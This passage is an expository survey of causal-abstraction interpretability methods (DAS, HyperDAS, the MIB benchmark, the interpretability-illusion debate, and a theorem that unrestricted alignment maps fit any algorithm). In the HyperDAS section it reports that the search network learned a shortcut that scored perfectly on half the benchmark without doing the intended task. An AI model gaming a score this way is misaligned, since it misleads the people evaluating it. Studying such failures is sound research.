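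These false successes were more robust than the one in the random LLaMA. Arora and colleagues trained each direction on 400 examples and scored it on 100 others, so the link from gender to "dog" and "give" worked on sentences the search had not seen. It probably did so because a trained language model does distinguish male from female subjects, and the search only had to connect that distinction to new words. Held-out examples can't expose such a connection, because they contain the same distinction.

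When selectivity is low, a large effect is weak evidence that DAS found the right direction for the real task, because DAS also gets large effects when there is nothing to find. Low selectivity doesn't show that the direction is wrong, however.

### A search that learned when not to swap

By 2025 the search itself could be a neural network. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to avoid trying every token position by hand. It takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the hidden states of the target model, Llama3-8B, on the base and source inputs. It then selects which tokens to swap between and which 128 of the 4,096 rotated coordinates to copy. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", a successful swap of the country makes Llama continue with "France".

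The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a swap changes the intended attribute and whether it leaves others alone. For instance, swapping a city's latitude should not change its country. The final score averages the success rates on these two tests. HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method, which always swapped at the last token of the name.

Sun and colleagues worried that a method this powerful could add new information to the target model instead of revealing what was already there. During development, they had found the second transformer using a shortcut. If the prompt asked which country Vienna is in and the instruction was to swap the latitude, the correct outcome was no change. The second transformer had access to both the question and the instruction, so it learned to swap nothing whenever the two named different attributes. This gave it a perfect score on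 half of the benchmark without separating latitude from country in the hidden state. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that mentions the attribute.

Another problem came from training with soft choices, which let the method mix several tokens. Sun and colleagues compared three versions with different penalties for mixing, and all three scored about 94% on one category of RAVEL when they were allowed to mix tokens. When each source token had to pair with one base token, the version with no penalty did badly, and the version with too large a penalty, which had learned to blend all the hidden states together, failed entirely.

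Even the final version of HyperDAS behaved oddly. For cities with three-token names, it almost always read from the last token of the source city and wrote to the second-to-last token of the base city. If a concept is stored in one place, reading and writing should use the same place. When Sun and colleagues built that requirement into the method, the average score fell to 76.9%, about the same as the earlier method. Most of the fall came from verbs, one of the five categories. The score for cities rose slightly, so reading and writing in different places did not help every category. In late layers, HyperDAS also intervened on punctuation in prompts written as computer code, where attributes were not previously known to be stored. We can't determine from the score whether this is a discovery about Llama or a side effect of the search.

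### The carry digit that rotations could not find

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare such methods on the same terms. In the part about locating variables, the benchmark supplies the algorithm and the pairs of inputs, and entrants supply a location in the network, an invertible map and a choice of coordinates. For most tasks the score is IIA, computed only on pairs where the model answers both inputs correctly. A hidden test set discourages tuning to the benchmark.

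The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. PCA finds the directions in which hidden states vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state using a few active features out of a very large number.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carry digit in addition |
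|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| A learned selection of neurons | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| A learned selection of PCA directions | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| A learned selection of autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| The whole hidden state | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS ranked first overall. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because DAS is the only one of the five methods that fits its directions to the algorithm, and they proposed it as an upper reference point for methods that don't. After CausalGym, the same advantage could also reflect better fitting rather than better discovery. MIB's results can't separate the two, because it scores raw IIA without subtracting what a method could achieve with arbitrary labels.

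Even DAS struggled in the last column, which tests for the addition algorithm taught in school, where the ones digits produce a carry that is added to the tens. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the base has a carry and the source doesn't, so swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama got 96% of the additions right, but DAS with a rotation reached only 65% at the best layer. A swap that did nothing should score about 25%, since half of the pairs always require a changed answer and the other half require one about half the time. The 65% is above that baseline but far too low to show that DAS had located the carry. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that processes numbers one digit at a time, every method scored at chance.

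Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. They hoped that more complex maps would do better, and a result from later in 2025 gave this some support. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team made significant gains in locating variables with low-dimensional and non-linear maps.

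By then, however, Sutter and colleagues had proved that a flexible enough map can make nearly any algorithm fit, so a better fit from a more flexible map no longer showed that the model contained the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later found that a much smaller increase in flexibility beyond rotations was enough to locate the carry falsely. The failure of DAS on the carry digit may have been one of its more informative results.

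### Rotations in 2026

Researchers still rely on DAS with rotations. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use it as the accuracy standard for a faster way to find locations, but they note that a high IIA alone does not establish an exact abstraction. Two other studies from 2026 show how much the supporting evidence can vary.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months as points on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around the circle. They used DAS with small sets of perpendicular directions, the same class of maps as a rotation, and swapped at most 8 directions for months and weekdays and at most 16 for hours and ordinary sums. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months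 to add gave an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and soon afterward swapping the answer gave an IIA of 100%. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the model seems to combine its inputs at layer 18 in all four tasks.

That result alone would be open to the objection from CausalGym, but their next experiment makes the objection much harder to sustain. They copied the hidden state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, using only directions that DAS had found separately for the two tasks. Llama answered "February", the fourteenth month if you keep counting past December. Such swaps gave the predicted month about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly by itself. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases,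 and never a month. DAS was not trained on swaps between tasks, so it could not have been fitted to these outcomes. Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block.

They concluded that Llama adds the numbers first and then converts the sum to a month. It appears to represent the sum with features that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. A model that adds this way may not need a separate carry, which would fit the first of the two explanations for MIB's result in the same model.

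In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) got a less clear-cut result with Boundless DAS, which also uses a rotation. Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she"), or fall back on a stereotype ("he"). Trinley and colleagues tested all three mechanisms in six models and could not rule out any mechanism in any model. IIA at the best layer ranged from 60% to 100%. In Gemma-2 9B, the three scores were 100%, 100% and 90%.

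Trinley and colleagues took this as a sign that the mechanisms coexist, but they noted that two mechanisms can both score well simply because they predict the same pronoun. So they froze each rotation and tested it on examples built to distinguish the mechanisms. In Gemma, the rotation for the latest pronoun scored 99% on examples meant to isolate that mechanism and 0% on those meant to isolate the stereotype. The rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype tended to succeed and fail together across the models, and they concluded that the two behave as one overlapping subspace.

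## 2023 to 2025: illusory pathways and rival algorithms, the first objections to a passing score

The "dog" and "give" controls showed that DAS can change a network's output even where the network has no mechanism for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way this can happen. They argued that swapping a single direction of the hidden state can produce the right answer by a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs, which they called an interpretability illusion.

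### How a swap can open an unused route

A simple example is a hidden state with two coordinates. The first varies across inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call this direction "causally disconnected". The second is 0 on every input, but any other value would change the output. They call this direction "dormant". Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is 0 in both the base and the source.

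Swapping along the diagonal between them does have an effect. Suppose the base's hidden state is (1, 0), the source's is (−1, 0), and the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. By the same formula as in CausalGym, the new state is

h* = h(b) + ((h(s) − h(b)) · v) v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the swap turns that difference into a change in the second, which changes the output. The new state is off-distribution because the second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary input. If v lies at an angle α from the disconnected axis, the change along the dormant axis is proportional to cos α × sin α. That product is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect should mix the two directions about equally.

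A toy network from the same paper shows that such a direction can get a perfect score. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ correctly changes the output to 5. But swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% for a direction that combines a unit that has no effect on the output with a unit that is always 0.

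### The experiment with names

In a transformer, feed-forward blocks are a likely place for this to happen. In GPT-2 Small, each one expands a token's hidden state from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, compresses the result back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the hidden state. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of them, so changes along those dimensions can't affect anything that follows.

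Makelov and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

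Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction that carries the position signal, once inside that block and once in the full hidden state after layer 8. In the test swaps, the base and source had the same two names in opposite orders, so a successful swap makes GPT-2 answer "John". The table shows how often this happened and how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name the swap removed on average. They measured preference as the log odds between the two names, so a figure above 100% means the preference reversed.

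| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The full hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
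| Only the part of that direction that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping activations along the DAS direction inside the block removed almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared once the researchers dropped its disconnected part. That part did nothing by itself, so the effect depended on combining it with the rest of the direction, as expected from the geometry.

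The direction in the full hidden state did much better. No part of the hidden state is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers treated the 192 dimensions read by three of the name-copying heads as the connected part. Keeping only the part of the direction in those dimensions weakened the intervention only slightly. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most affects those heads' attention. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

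The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that DAS had not seen, so overfitting can't explain the result in the block. The block's learned weights don't explain it either, because the effect was even larger when Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside a block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The block's position, between heads that send a signal and heads that receive it, seemed to matter more than anything it had learned. The researchers therefore expect to find such a direction in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components.

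They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block to make the model give one landmark's city for the other. Swapping along this direction often worked, but swapping only the connected part of the direction, or the whole block, did not. They also studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one block. In layers 20 to 35, its edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that intervention again depended on a disconnected part. This could explain why ROME works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

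Other studies can reuse these experiments as checks. A researcher can split a learned direction into its connected and disconnected parts, test whether the connected part alone is enough to produce the effect, and measure how much each part varies between inputs. Swapping the whole component gives a useful comparison. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the full hidden state, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token must go through it. They also recommend confirming the result by finding which components write to the direction and which read from it.

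### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that such directions are probably common, but rejected the word "illusion". They saw these directions as facts about how networks represent things, which an interpretability method should be able to find.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a good direction can also have a disconnected part. In the toy network, h₃ is the one direction that everyone agrees carries the input. But raising h₂ by 1 and lowering h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ is not perpendicular to all the directions that have no effect on the output. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that swapping along the connected part alone, with 1 as the base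 and 5 as the source, gives 1.8 instead of 5. This loses 80% of the effect, so the check would reject h₃.

The calculation is flawed because the formula for a swap needs a vector of length 1, and the connected part has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it removes the loss completely and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the illusory direction also passes the check. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and the connected parts of both candidates point along that direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the candidates in this network, which is a different weakness from wrongly rejecting h₃. GPT-2's block has 768 dimensions that can affect the output, so the connected parts of two candidates can point in different directions there.

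Earlier layers determine the directions in which hidden states vary, and later layers determine which directions affect the output. These directions need not match, so a direction that carries a variable will often have a part that later layers ignore. Having such a disconnected part is therefore not a fault in itself. The stronger evidence of an illusion in the GPT-2 experiment is that removing the disconnected part mostly eliminated the effect.

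Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network can be described in different coordinates. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 and keep h₃, the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output. The supposedly illusory direction then carries a copy of the input, whose contribution another coordinate cancels. Perhaps the block in GPT-2 likewise contains two position signals that cancel, and the swap changes only one of them.

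Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility. They accept that the choice between the two descriptions of the toy network is arbitrary, and that they can't rule out cancelling signals in GPT-2. They think such signals are unlikely because the direction also appeared with random weights, and because the same explanation would have to hold for every block between the two groups of heads. Their argument seems plausible to me, but it doesn't prove that the signals are absent.

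The two sides also disagree about the experimental results. Wu and colleagues argue that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right. They note that a swap can remove half of a preference without changing behaviour, for example by moving the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. GPT-2's preference was much stronger than in this example, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that preference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so a change in one place will rarely flip the answer by itself.

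The criticism of the experiment with facts is harder to answer. The researchers used DAS to train each direction on one pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that this tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy, and that the directions would probably fail on other facts. But their criticism also supports the original paper's warning that success with such a direction doesn't show where a model stores a fact.

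When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got almost the same numbers, with an IIA of 70% in the full hidden state after layer 8 and 4% inside the feed-forward block. The original study therefore showed that DAS can find a direction whose effect relies on a normally unused route, but not that such a direction gets a high IIA on unseen inputs in a language model. The strongest version that study reported, with 100 directions in the block, flipped 13% of answers. High scores of a related kind came only in 2026, with parasite features, which need maps slightly more flexible than a rotation.

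### What counts as setting a variable

Part of the disagreement is about what a causal claim means. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a causal model makes testable predictions only once someone specifies which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will leave A alone. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A stays the same, and she takes this as confirmation. Her prediction can't fail, because she accepts an action as the right intervention only if it leaves A alone. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the rule for what counts as an intervention is circular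 in this way, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment. They also prove that four plausible requirements for such a rule can't all hold unless it is circular, so a researcher who wants to avoid circularity has to give up at least one. They argue that causal abstraction also needs an explicit rule for what counts as an intervention.

In a DAS experiment, researchers act by changing some numbers in the hidden state, and they claim that this change sets a variable such as "the repeated name came first". If any change with the predicted effect on the output counts as setting the variable, the diagonal direction in the toy network is as good as h₃. The diagonal doesn't qualify if the change must also work through a route the network uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues apply something like the stricter rule, and Wu and colleagues are closer to the looser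 one. The looser rule brings DAS nearer to Sofia's position, because DAS selects a direction for having the predicted effect. The reasoning is not fully circular as long as the direction can still fail on new swaps.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the dispute is resolved once each side states its goals. A direction that lets people predict and control a network can be useful even if it misrepresents the mechanism. Their experiments also revealed a separate problem. Even without a learned map, several algorithms can pass on the same network, and one algorithm can pass in several places.

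They trained networks small enough to search the possible explanations exhaustively. The main task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT, with at most three steps in a row. To test a formula, they tried assigning its intermediate values to every possible set of neurons and looked for assignments with an IIA of 100%.

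In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they tested just two formulas by hand. Both passed, with a total of 159 perfect alignments. They also searched in the opposite order, without using swaps. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, then for logic gates that match each neuron's activity. This search found 85 subnetworks with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

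As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations from the other method rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs did not significantly change the number of alignments.

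The counts overstate how much some of these explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. They list all four formulas that passed for one XOR network. Each works out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, though with some labels reversed, and two then repeat a check unnecessarily. Someone who chose the "wrong" formula would still have a fairly good idea of what the network does.

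The task also gives a false explanation few chances to fail. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so each variable can be tested with only 16 swaps. On hierarchical equality, which has far more possible inputs, IIA clearly separated the two-verdict algorithm from the one that carries the first item forward. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers alone, although they did not test those with swaps.

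Choosing the simplest explanation would not always decide between rival algorithms, since one may need only one more neuron than the other. Wu and colleagues had already accepted that a complex network is likely to have several different abstractions that are all fully correct. On that view, a perfect IIA supports the claim that an algorithm is one correct description of the network, but not that it is the only one.

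Even so, most candidates failed the test. In the XOR network with the full list, 52 of the 56 formulas had no perfect alignment anywhere, although all of them compute XOR correctly. DAS flipped only a small share of answers from inside GPT-2's feed-forward block, but it succeeded in the hidden state after layer 8. Both objections concern particular false or rival passes. In July 2025, Sutter and colleagues published a theorem about a more serious failure, in which an unrestricted map lets almost every algorithm pass on almost every network.

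## July 2025: the proof that an unrestricted map fits any algorithm to any network

When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023, they left non-linear alignment maps to future work. In a paper published in July 2025 and presented at NeurIPS, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel concluded that a perfect score means almost nothing if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that under five fairly weak conditions, some such map gives an IIA of 100% for any algorithm that solves the network's task.

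### What the theorem states

By the theorem, the algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network. This abstraction has to hold both when one variable is swapped and when several are swapped at once, each from its own source input.

"Distributed" means that the researcher may transform each layer's activations with any invertible function before assigning the resulting coordinates to variables. DAS does the same but allows only rotations.

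An intervention is "input-restricted" if every value it swaps in comes from a run of the network, either on an ordinary input or on an input with earlier swaps in place. IIA uses interventions of this kind, so the theorem guarantees a perfect score over all pairs of base and source.

Sutter and colleagues allow this freedom only in the hidden layers. The input layer is the input itself, and the output is the network's most probable answer. A map therefore can't succeed by relabelling "yes" as "no" after the network has finished.

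"Any algorithm" also means only those that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't imply that a network trained to add numbers also implements a method for sorting them. But it does cover different ways of solving the same task, like the three algorithms for hierarchical equality, and researchers introduced interchange interventions to tell such algorithms apart.

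### The five conditions

The inputs have to be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. Finite texts can be numbered this way even though there are infinitely many of them, and there are only finitely many images of a given resolution. The hierarchical equality task uses lists of real numbers, which are uncountable in theory. But a computer stores each number with limited precision, so in practice there are finitely many of those inputs too.

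Different inputs also have to give different hidden states at every layer, which means the map from inputs to hidden states must be injective. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality doesn't meet this condition, because its first layer turns 16 inputs into only 9 different hidden states. For example, first pairs of (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h₁ = h₂ = 0.

This rules out at least one false pass at that layer, for the algorithm that carries the first item forward. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0), taking the first item from the source (0, 0, 0, 0) should leave the answer at yes, and taking it from the source (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the answer to no, since the first pair becomes (1, 0). But both sources give the same hidden state, so the two swaps have the same result under any map, and one of them must fail.

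The next condition is that at every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it without a tie for first place. Any answer the network gives on an ordinary input already meets this condition, because the hidden states from that run lead to it. The condition therefore matters only for answers that the algorithm gives after a swap but the network never gives by itself. It could fail in language models with large vocabularies. GPT-2 Small, for example, scores about 50,000 tokens using only 768 numbers, so some tokens might never come first whatever those numbers are. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

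The algorithm also has to fit inside the network. Each variable needs its own neuron, a variable computed from another must be in a later layer than that one, and every layer needs at least one spare neuron. The two-verdict algorithm needs only one hidden layer with three neurons. A language model the size of Alpaca has room for much larger algorithms, but not for one with a hundred steps in sequence.

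Finally, the network has to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable because researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that can't do the task. Taken literally, the condition allows no mistakes, so Alpaca would not have met it on the price questions. But the proof depends very little on this condition.

### Why transformers keep their inputs apart

The theorem's relevance to language models depends heavily on whether they are injective, meaning that they give different texts different hidden states at every layer. This isn't obvious, because several of their components can discard information. Sutter and colleagues therefore proved a companion theorem about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An untrained transformer is injective with probability 1 if its initial weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution.

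The proof isolates a single weight. Take two texts whose hidden states differ at some token when they enter a block of the network. The block adds a list of numbers to each state. If it adds the same list to both, the states still differ. If it adds different lists, the results can coincide only when the weights satisfy a certain equation. Solving that equation for one suitable weight w gives

w = c / (m₁ − m₂)

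Here m₁ and m₂ are the different numbers that w multiplies in the two runs, and c depends on everything else. Only one value of w satisfies the equation, and a random draw from a continuous range has probability 0 of hitting one exact value. There are countably many pairs of texts, so the probability that at least one pair coincides is at most a sum of countably many zeros, which is 0.

This proof covers only untrained networks, and it compares the hidden states at all token positions together. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers with smooth activation functions and a limit on text length, the hidden state at the last token alone almost surely identifies the whole text. They also proved that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

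The argument relies on the squared distance between two texts' hidden states, which is a smooth enough function of the weights that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two texts shows that it isn't zero everywhere. A training step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't collapse a region with volume into a set without any.

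Nikolaou and colleagues then made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two texts with the same hidden state. Giving two tokens identical embeddings would make some texts share a hidden state, and rounding the weights coarsely could too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output probabilities. It also notes that the proof assumes real numbers, while actual models use numbers of finite precision.

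Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a program that recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one matches. An unrestricted alignment map can use all the information this program recovers, even though the network itself may never use most of it.

### Building the map for four inputs

The proof is easiest to follow in a network with four possible inputs. Suppose the network must say whether two items p and q, each 0 or 1, are the same. Its hidden state has two numbers. The first is already the final answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the network outputs yes when it is positive. The second is a serial number for the input and has no effect on the output.

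| Input | p and q | Correct answer | Hidden state | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | yes | (1, 11) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | no | (−1, 22) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | 1, 0 | no | (−1, 33) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | 1, 1 | yes | (1, 44) | (4, 4) |

The algorithm we want to fit stores p in a variable V and then checks whether V equals q. The network does nothing like this after the hidden layer, because it has already computed the answer by then.

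We first give the four hidden states the new coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. We assign the first coordinate to V and leave the second unassigned. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. With input 3 as the source and input 1 as the base, the result is (3, 1).

Of the 16 pairs of base and source, four use the same input for both, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer. The other 12 give combinations such as (3, 1), which no input produces. We haven't yet decided which hidden states these combinations stand for, so we can choose states that suit the algorithm.

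For (3, 1), V takes the value 1 from input 3, while q is 0 in input 1. These differ, so the algorithm's answer is no, and we need an unused hidden state with a negative first number. One such state is (−1, 31). For (4, 2), V is 1 and q is 1, so the answer is yes and (1, 42) will do. The same procedure settles every combination:

| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | yes (network's own answer) | no | yes | no |
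| Source 2 | yes | no (network's own answer) | yes | no |
| Source 3 | no | yes | no (network's own answer) | yes |
| Source 4 | no | yes | no | yes (network's own answer) |

We now have 16 hidden states, each with its own coordinate pair. To get an invertible function on the whole plane, we can let the map exchange each hidden state with its coordinate pair and leave every other point where it is. All 16 swaps then succeed, so IIA is 100%.

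To fit a different algorithm, we only need to choose the 12 new points differently. For example, if V stores q instead of p, the answer for (3, 1) becomes yes, and we can use (1, 31) instead of (−1, 31). There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill in the 12 answers, and a map exists for each.

The algorithm runs in the map rather than in the network. A combination such as (3, 1) fully identifies both the source and the base, so it contains everything needed to compute the algorithm's answer. The map then supplies a hidden state that makes the network give this answer. To pass the test, the network only needs to have some hidden states that lead to yes and others that lead to no.

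Only the four cases with the same base and source depend on how the network treats ordinary inputs. If it got all four inputs wrong, the same construction would still give an IIA of 75%. With 1,000 inputs, only 1,000 of the million pairs have the same base and source, so a network that was always wrong could score 99.9%. This makes it less surprising that Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect scores in networks that can't do their tasks.

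### From four inputs to infinitely many

The general proof has to show that there are always enough unused hidden states. Countably many inputs produce countably many hidden states, but a coordinate can take any of uncountably many real values. Each hidden state can therefore get new coordinates that no other state shares, so any one of them is enough to identify it. Swaps recombine these coordinates, but the number of combinations is still countable.

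There are far more hidden states than combinations that need one. If one hidden state leads to a given answer without a tie, all sufficiently close states lead to it too, because the network's output changes continuously with the hidden state. Even a tiny region around that state contains uncountably many points. Ordinary inputs use only countably many of these, so enough remain to give every combination its own.

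An algorithm with several successive steps needs variables at several layers. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction from the first layer to the last, leaving a layer unchanged if it has no variables assigned to it. The unassigned coordinates record all earlier variables, including any that a swap has changed, so a map at a later layer can still recover the algorithm's correct output. This works only if the network keeps the states created by earlier swaps distinct, as well as those that come from ordinary inputs.

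The proof relies on real numbers with unlimited precision, so the construction needs some adjustment on an actual computer. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a single coordinate can't identify every text that a language model might receive. Using many coordinates for each variable would help, and researchers often do this with DAS anyway.

### A milder case

A suspicious map can be simpler than this lookup table. In the second circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, D₁ holds the first comparison and D₂ holds the final answer. If we replace D₂ with a coordinate for whether D₁ equals D₂, the circuit appears to implement the two-verdict algorithm.

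This map is a single short rule that works on every input. It never creates an off-distribution state, because all four combinations of D₁ and D₂ occur on ordinary inputs. But in the theorem's construction, every swap between different inputs creates a state that no input produces. A check for off-distribution states could therefore detect the theorem's map, but not this one.

Forcing the first verdict to "different" changes one variable in the algorithm, but in the circuit we have to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it ignores the first pair and outputs yes exactly when the members of the second pair differ. Setting D₂ to a constant wouldn't work, because its correct value still depends on the second pair.

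One could argue that this circuit implements the two-verdict algorithm, since D₁ and D₂ together determine both verdicts by a simple rule. That argument is much harder to make for the maps in the theorem, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call "rather gerrymandered". They also connect the theorem to older philosophical arguments about whether almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

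### A map that exists but may be impossible to learn

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. It also gives no reason to expect a map fitted to some inputs to work on others. If we add a fifth input to the small network, we get eight new combinations of different inputs, and nothing about the first 12 determines where these should go. We would have to run the algorithm again to find out. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

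They ran into this problem when they tried to fit the algorithm that carries the first item forward to a network trained on hierarchical equality. Their alignment map was an invertible neural network. With 1,000 training swaps, it reached an IIA of over 99% on those swaps, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%, even on the training swaps.

Sutter and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the network had merged some inputs and the theorem therefore didn't apply. They checked 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, and repeating the check with different random seeds gave the same result. However, many hidden states were very close together. The closest inputs they found were about 0.085 apart on average across the repetitions, while the closest hidden states in the first layer were about 0.0006 apart. For inputs with different answers, the closest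 hidden states were about 0.024 apart.

The network had kept the distinctions it needed for its answer and nearly erased the others. A map for the first-item algorithm has to recover those other distinctions, and Sutter and colleagues think their map lacked the capacity to do this. The low score therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. It also isn't strong evidence against the algorithm, because a larger map might have succeeded.

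Testing on new inputs should expose a map that has only memorised combinations. In one experiment, a map fitted to an untrained language model failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. But other learned maps worked on unseen swaps, even in untrained networks. The theorem doesn't explain why they did, and Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

### Why rotations escape the construction

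A rotation can manage the first step of the proof. If we rotate the plane of the four-input network by almost any angle, each of the four hidden states gets a different value on each coordinate. But a rotation doesn't let us choose separately where each combination goes. For any linear map, a swap with source s and base b gives

h*(s, b) = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b))

Here P is a fixed matrix that keeps the part of the difference belonging to the swapped coordinates. Once we have chosen the map, the two original hidden states completely determine the new one. If we also make the swap in the opposite direction and add the results, the terms with P cancel:

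h*(s, b) + h*(b, s) = h(s) + h(b)

Whatever a swap adds to one hidden state, the reverse swap must subtract from the other.

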